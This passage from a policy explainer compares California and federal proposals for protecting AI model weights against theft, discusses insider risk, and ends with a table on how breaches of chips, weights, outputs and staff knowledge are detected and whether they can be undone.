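California requires a company to describe its security publicly and can fine it for not following that description. The company has to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it might not have to report anything if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for spying.

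The federal bills focus more on what models can do than on who might steal them. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities and could extend the review by another 30.

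The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents, and its original version would override some state laws for three years (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

None of these measures sets a specific standard such as RAND's SL4. The chip rule, by contrast, sets a numerical limit that an exporter can check. A similar rule for weights could cap the number of people with access or require a company to store the weights on isolated machines. Such a rule would be harder to write, because security methods change quickly, and compliance would be harder to check, because an inspector would need to see a company's internal systems.

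Disclosing more about AI models does not necessarily help spies. Toner argues that governments mostly need to know what a model can do and how its developer manages the risks, which overlaps little with the secrets a rival would want.

Staff are the hardest to regulate because they can take a method to a new employer in their heads. Toner says state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff closely enough to catch insider threats. She also warns against broad restrictions on foreigners, who do much of the research at American AI companies. Researchers who went home because of such restrictions would take with them the knowledge the restrictions were meant to protect.

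### What can a government detect and undo?

A government can act on most of the items below before they reach a rival, but its options afterwards differ a great deal.

| What is controlled | How a breach comes to light | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Shipping records, orders for spare parts, requests for servicing | Partly. The supplier can stop servicing a machine, which may keep running for years |
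| Chips | Trade statistics, resale listings, location software | Rarely. Smuggled chips usually stay where they are until they are obsolete |
| Remote access to chips | The data centre's customer checks and usage records | Yes for future use, but not for models already trained |
| Weights | Access logs and unusual network traffic for theft, if anyone notices. Open release is public | No |
| Outputs | Patterns in the questions, linked accounts, shared payment details | The company can close the accounts but can't recover the answers |
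| People and their knowledge | Staff vetting, records of copied files, a rival's hiring | No. A court can punish someone who takes secrets but can't make them forget |
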